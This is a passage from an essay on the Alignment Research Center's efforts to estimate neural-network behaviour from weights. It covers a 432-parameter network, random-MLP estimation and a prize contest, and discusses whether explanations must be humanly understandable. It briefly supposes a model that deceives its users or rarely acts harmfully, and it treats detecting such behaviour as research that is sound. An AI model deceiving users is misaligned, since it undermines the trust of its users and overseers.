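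Going through the regions one at a time works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input, ARC's researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network, but they are less certain.

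### A network with 432 parameters

ARC's researchers have not managed to explain a network with only 16 hidden units that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Running it on 10,000 random inputs takes about 29 million multiplications and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could match that precision, with no more computation, by reasoning from the weights.

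Researchers understand several of the network's units. One holds roughly the largest number so far minus the most recent one. Others do the same but ignore one particular number when finding the largest. For example, after the network has read 4, 9 and 6, the first unit holds 9 − 6 = 3, while a unit that ignores the 9 holds 6 − 6 = 0. The difference between the two units shows that 9 is the largest number. Without it the largest is 6, so 6 is the second-largest.

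ARC's researchers used this idea to build a network by hand. It has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time. But someone who can build a network for a task may still be unable to explain a trained network that does it. The researchers could describe five of the trained network's 16 units because those have few strong connections, but most of the other eleven are more densely connected. Most of the 16 units have no known counterpart in the handmade network. The approximations that describe the first few units also become less accurate for the more complicated ones.

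Some readers of the post tried to fill in the rest. One of them, Keane, sorted units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that the comparators behave differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. He wrote that he still didn't understand the whole picture. Descriptions like his could help people see what the network is doing, but they don't meet ARC's standard until someone can calculate the network's accuracy from them.

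### Progress since January 2026

ARC's main advance since then concerns untrained networks. In May 2026, its researchers published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, about ordinary feedforward networks with random weights. They wanted to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it.

A single ReLU unit shows why this can work. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. ARC's method passes an approximate description of the whole distribution through the network, layer by layer, and tracks how far that distribution departs from a bell curve.

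For a fixed number of layers and a given accuracy, the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the network's width for sampling, but only in proportion to the width for the new method. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the new method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was often slower on actual hardware because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

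The method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular relationships among units can matter a great deal, and the method doesn't identify which ones to follow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve this by updating a set of hints at every training step. ARC's *Competing with sampling* also discusses progress on trained two-layer networks. Even for random weights, nobody knows how to match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when high accuracy is needed.

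The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened the problem to others through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These networks also have random weights. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

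### Whether understanding has to fit in a human mind

ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. It is looking for an algorithm that can estimate whatever someone wants to know about a network from its weights, without anyone having to follow the calculation. Such estimates could be especially useful for rare events. If a model does something harmful once in a billion prompts, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. On random networks, ARC's method could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times lower than sampling could detect with similar effort.

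De Regt and Dieks would not count an estimate like this as understanding in itself, because it would not give any scientist the ability to see what follows from the theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with people. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

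Small networks give this conjecture mixed support. People can now follow the waves in networks that add, and the networks that multiply looked unreadable until someone tried the right mathematics. This history fits well with De Regt and Dieks's view that intelligibility changes with people's skills. But even highly skilled researchers have so far been unable to understand the network with 432 parameters, and a language model also has to store a great many facts that don't follow from any principle.

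People mostly decide for themselves whether an explanation of a network is good enough. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and note that its researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Nguyen observes a similar problem in debates over whether AI systems understand anything, where some people judge by success at tasks and others by the internal processes behind that success. By the first standard, an algorithm that reliably predicts a network's behavior understands the network as well as any person could.

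Computers can already check some explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image classifiers and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs, even if no one can say what the circuit does. Ordinary tests check only separate points, and networks A and B show how much can differ between those points.

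Mathematicians faced a similar question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked far more cases than anyone could comfortably check by hand. The proof gave people good reason to believe the theorem, but many felt it did not show why the theorem was true. A good reason to believe a model is safe may be enough for someone deciding whether to release it, even if they don't know why it is safe.

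Even if a machine can produce the proof, people first have to understand the claim well enough to state it exactly. Gross and colleagues' method works for any formally defined measure of performance. "Outputs the largest number" has a formal definition, but nobody has one for "deceives its users". Writing one would probably require knowing a good deal about what deception looks like in a model's outputs or activations.

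Requiring that everything fit in a human mind also has a drawback. If Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short explanation for why noise is harmless, then nobody will ever fully understand such networks by that standard, however well people can predict the networks' behavior.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, which a person can read, that a certain calculation gives a valid guarantee for any network of this type. The second is the calculation for one network, which a computer carries out and which takes about two million operations even in the shorter proofs. A readable argument is not enough for understanding, because the argument for running every input is only a sentence long and explains nothing about the network. The proof that guarantees 70.2% accuracy takes about 67 million times less calculation than running every input, and writing it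 required knowing that the network attends to larger numbers and copies them.
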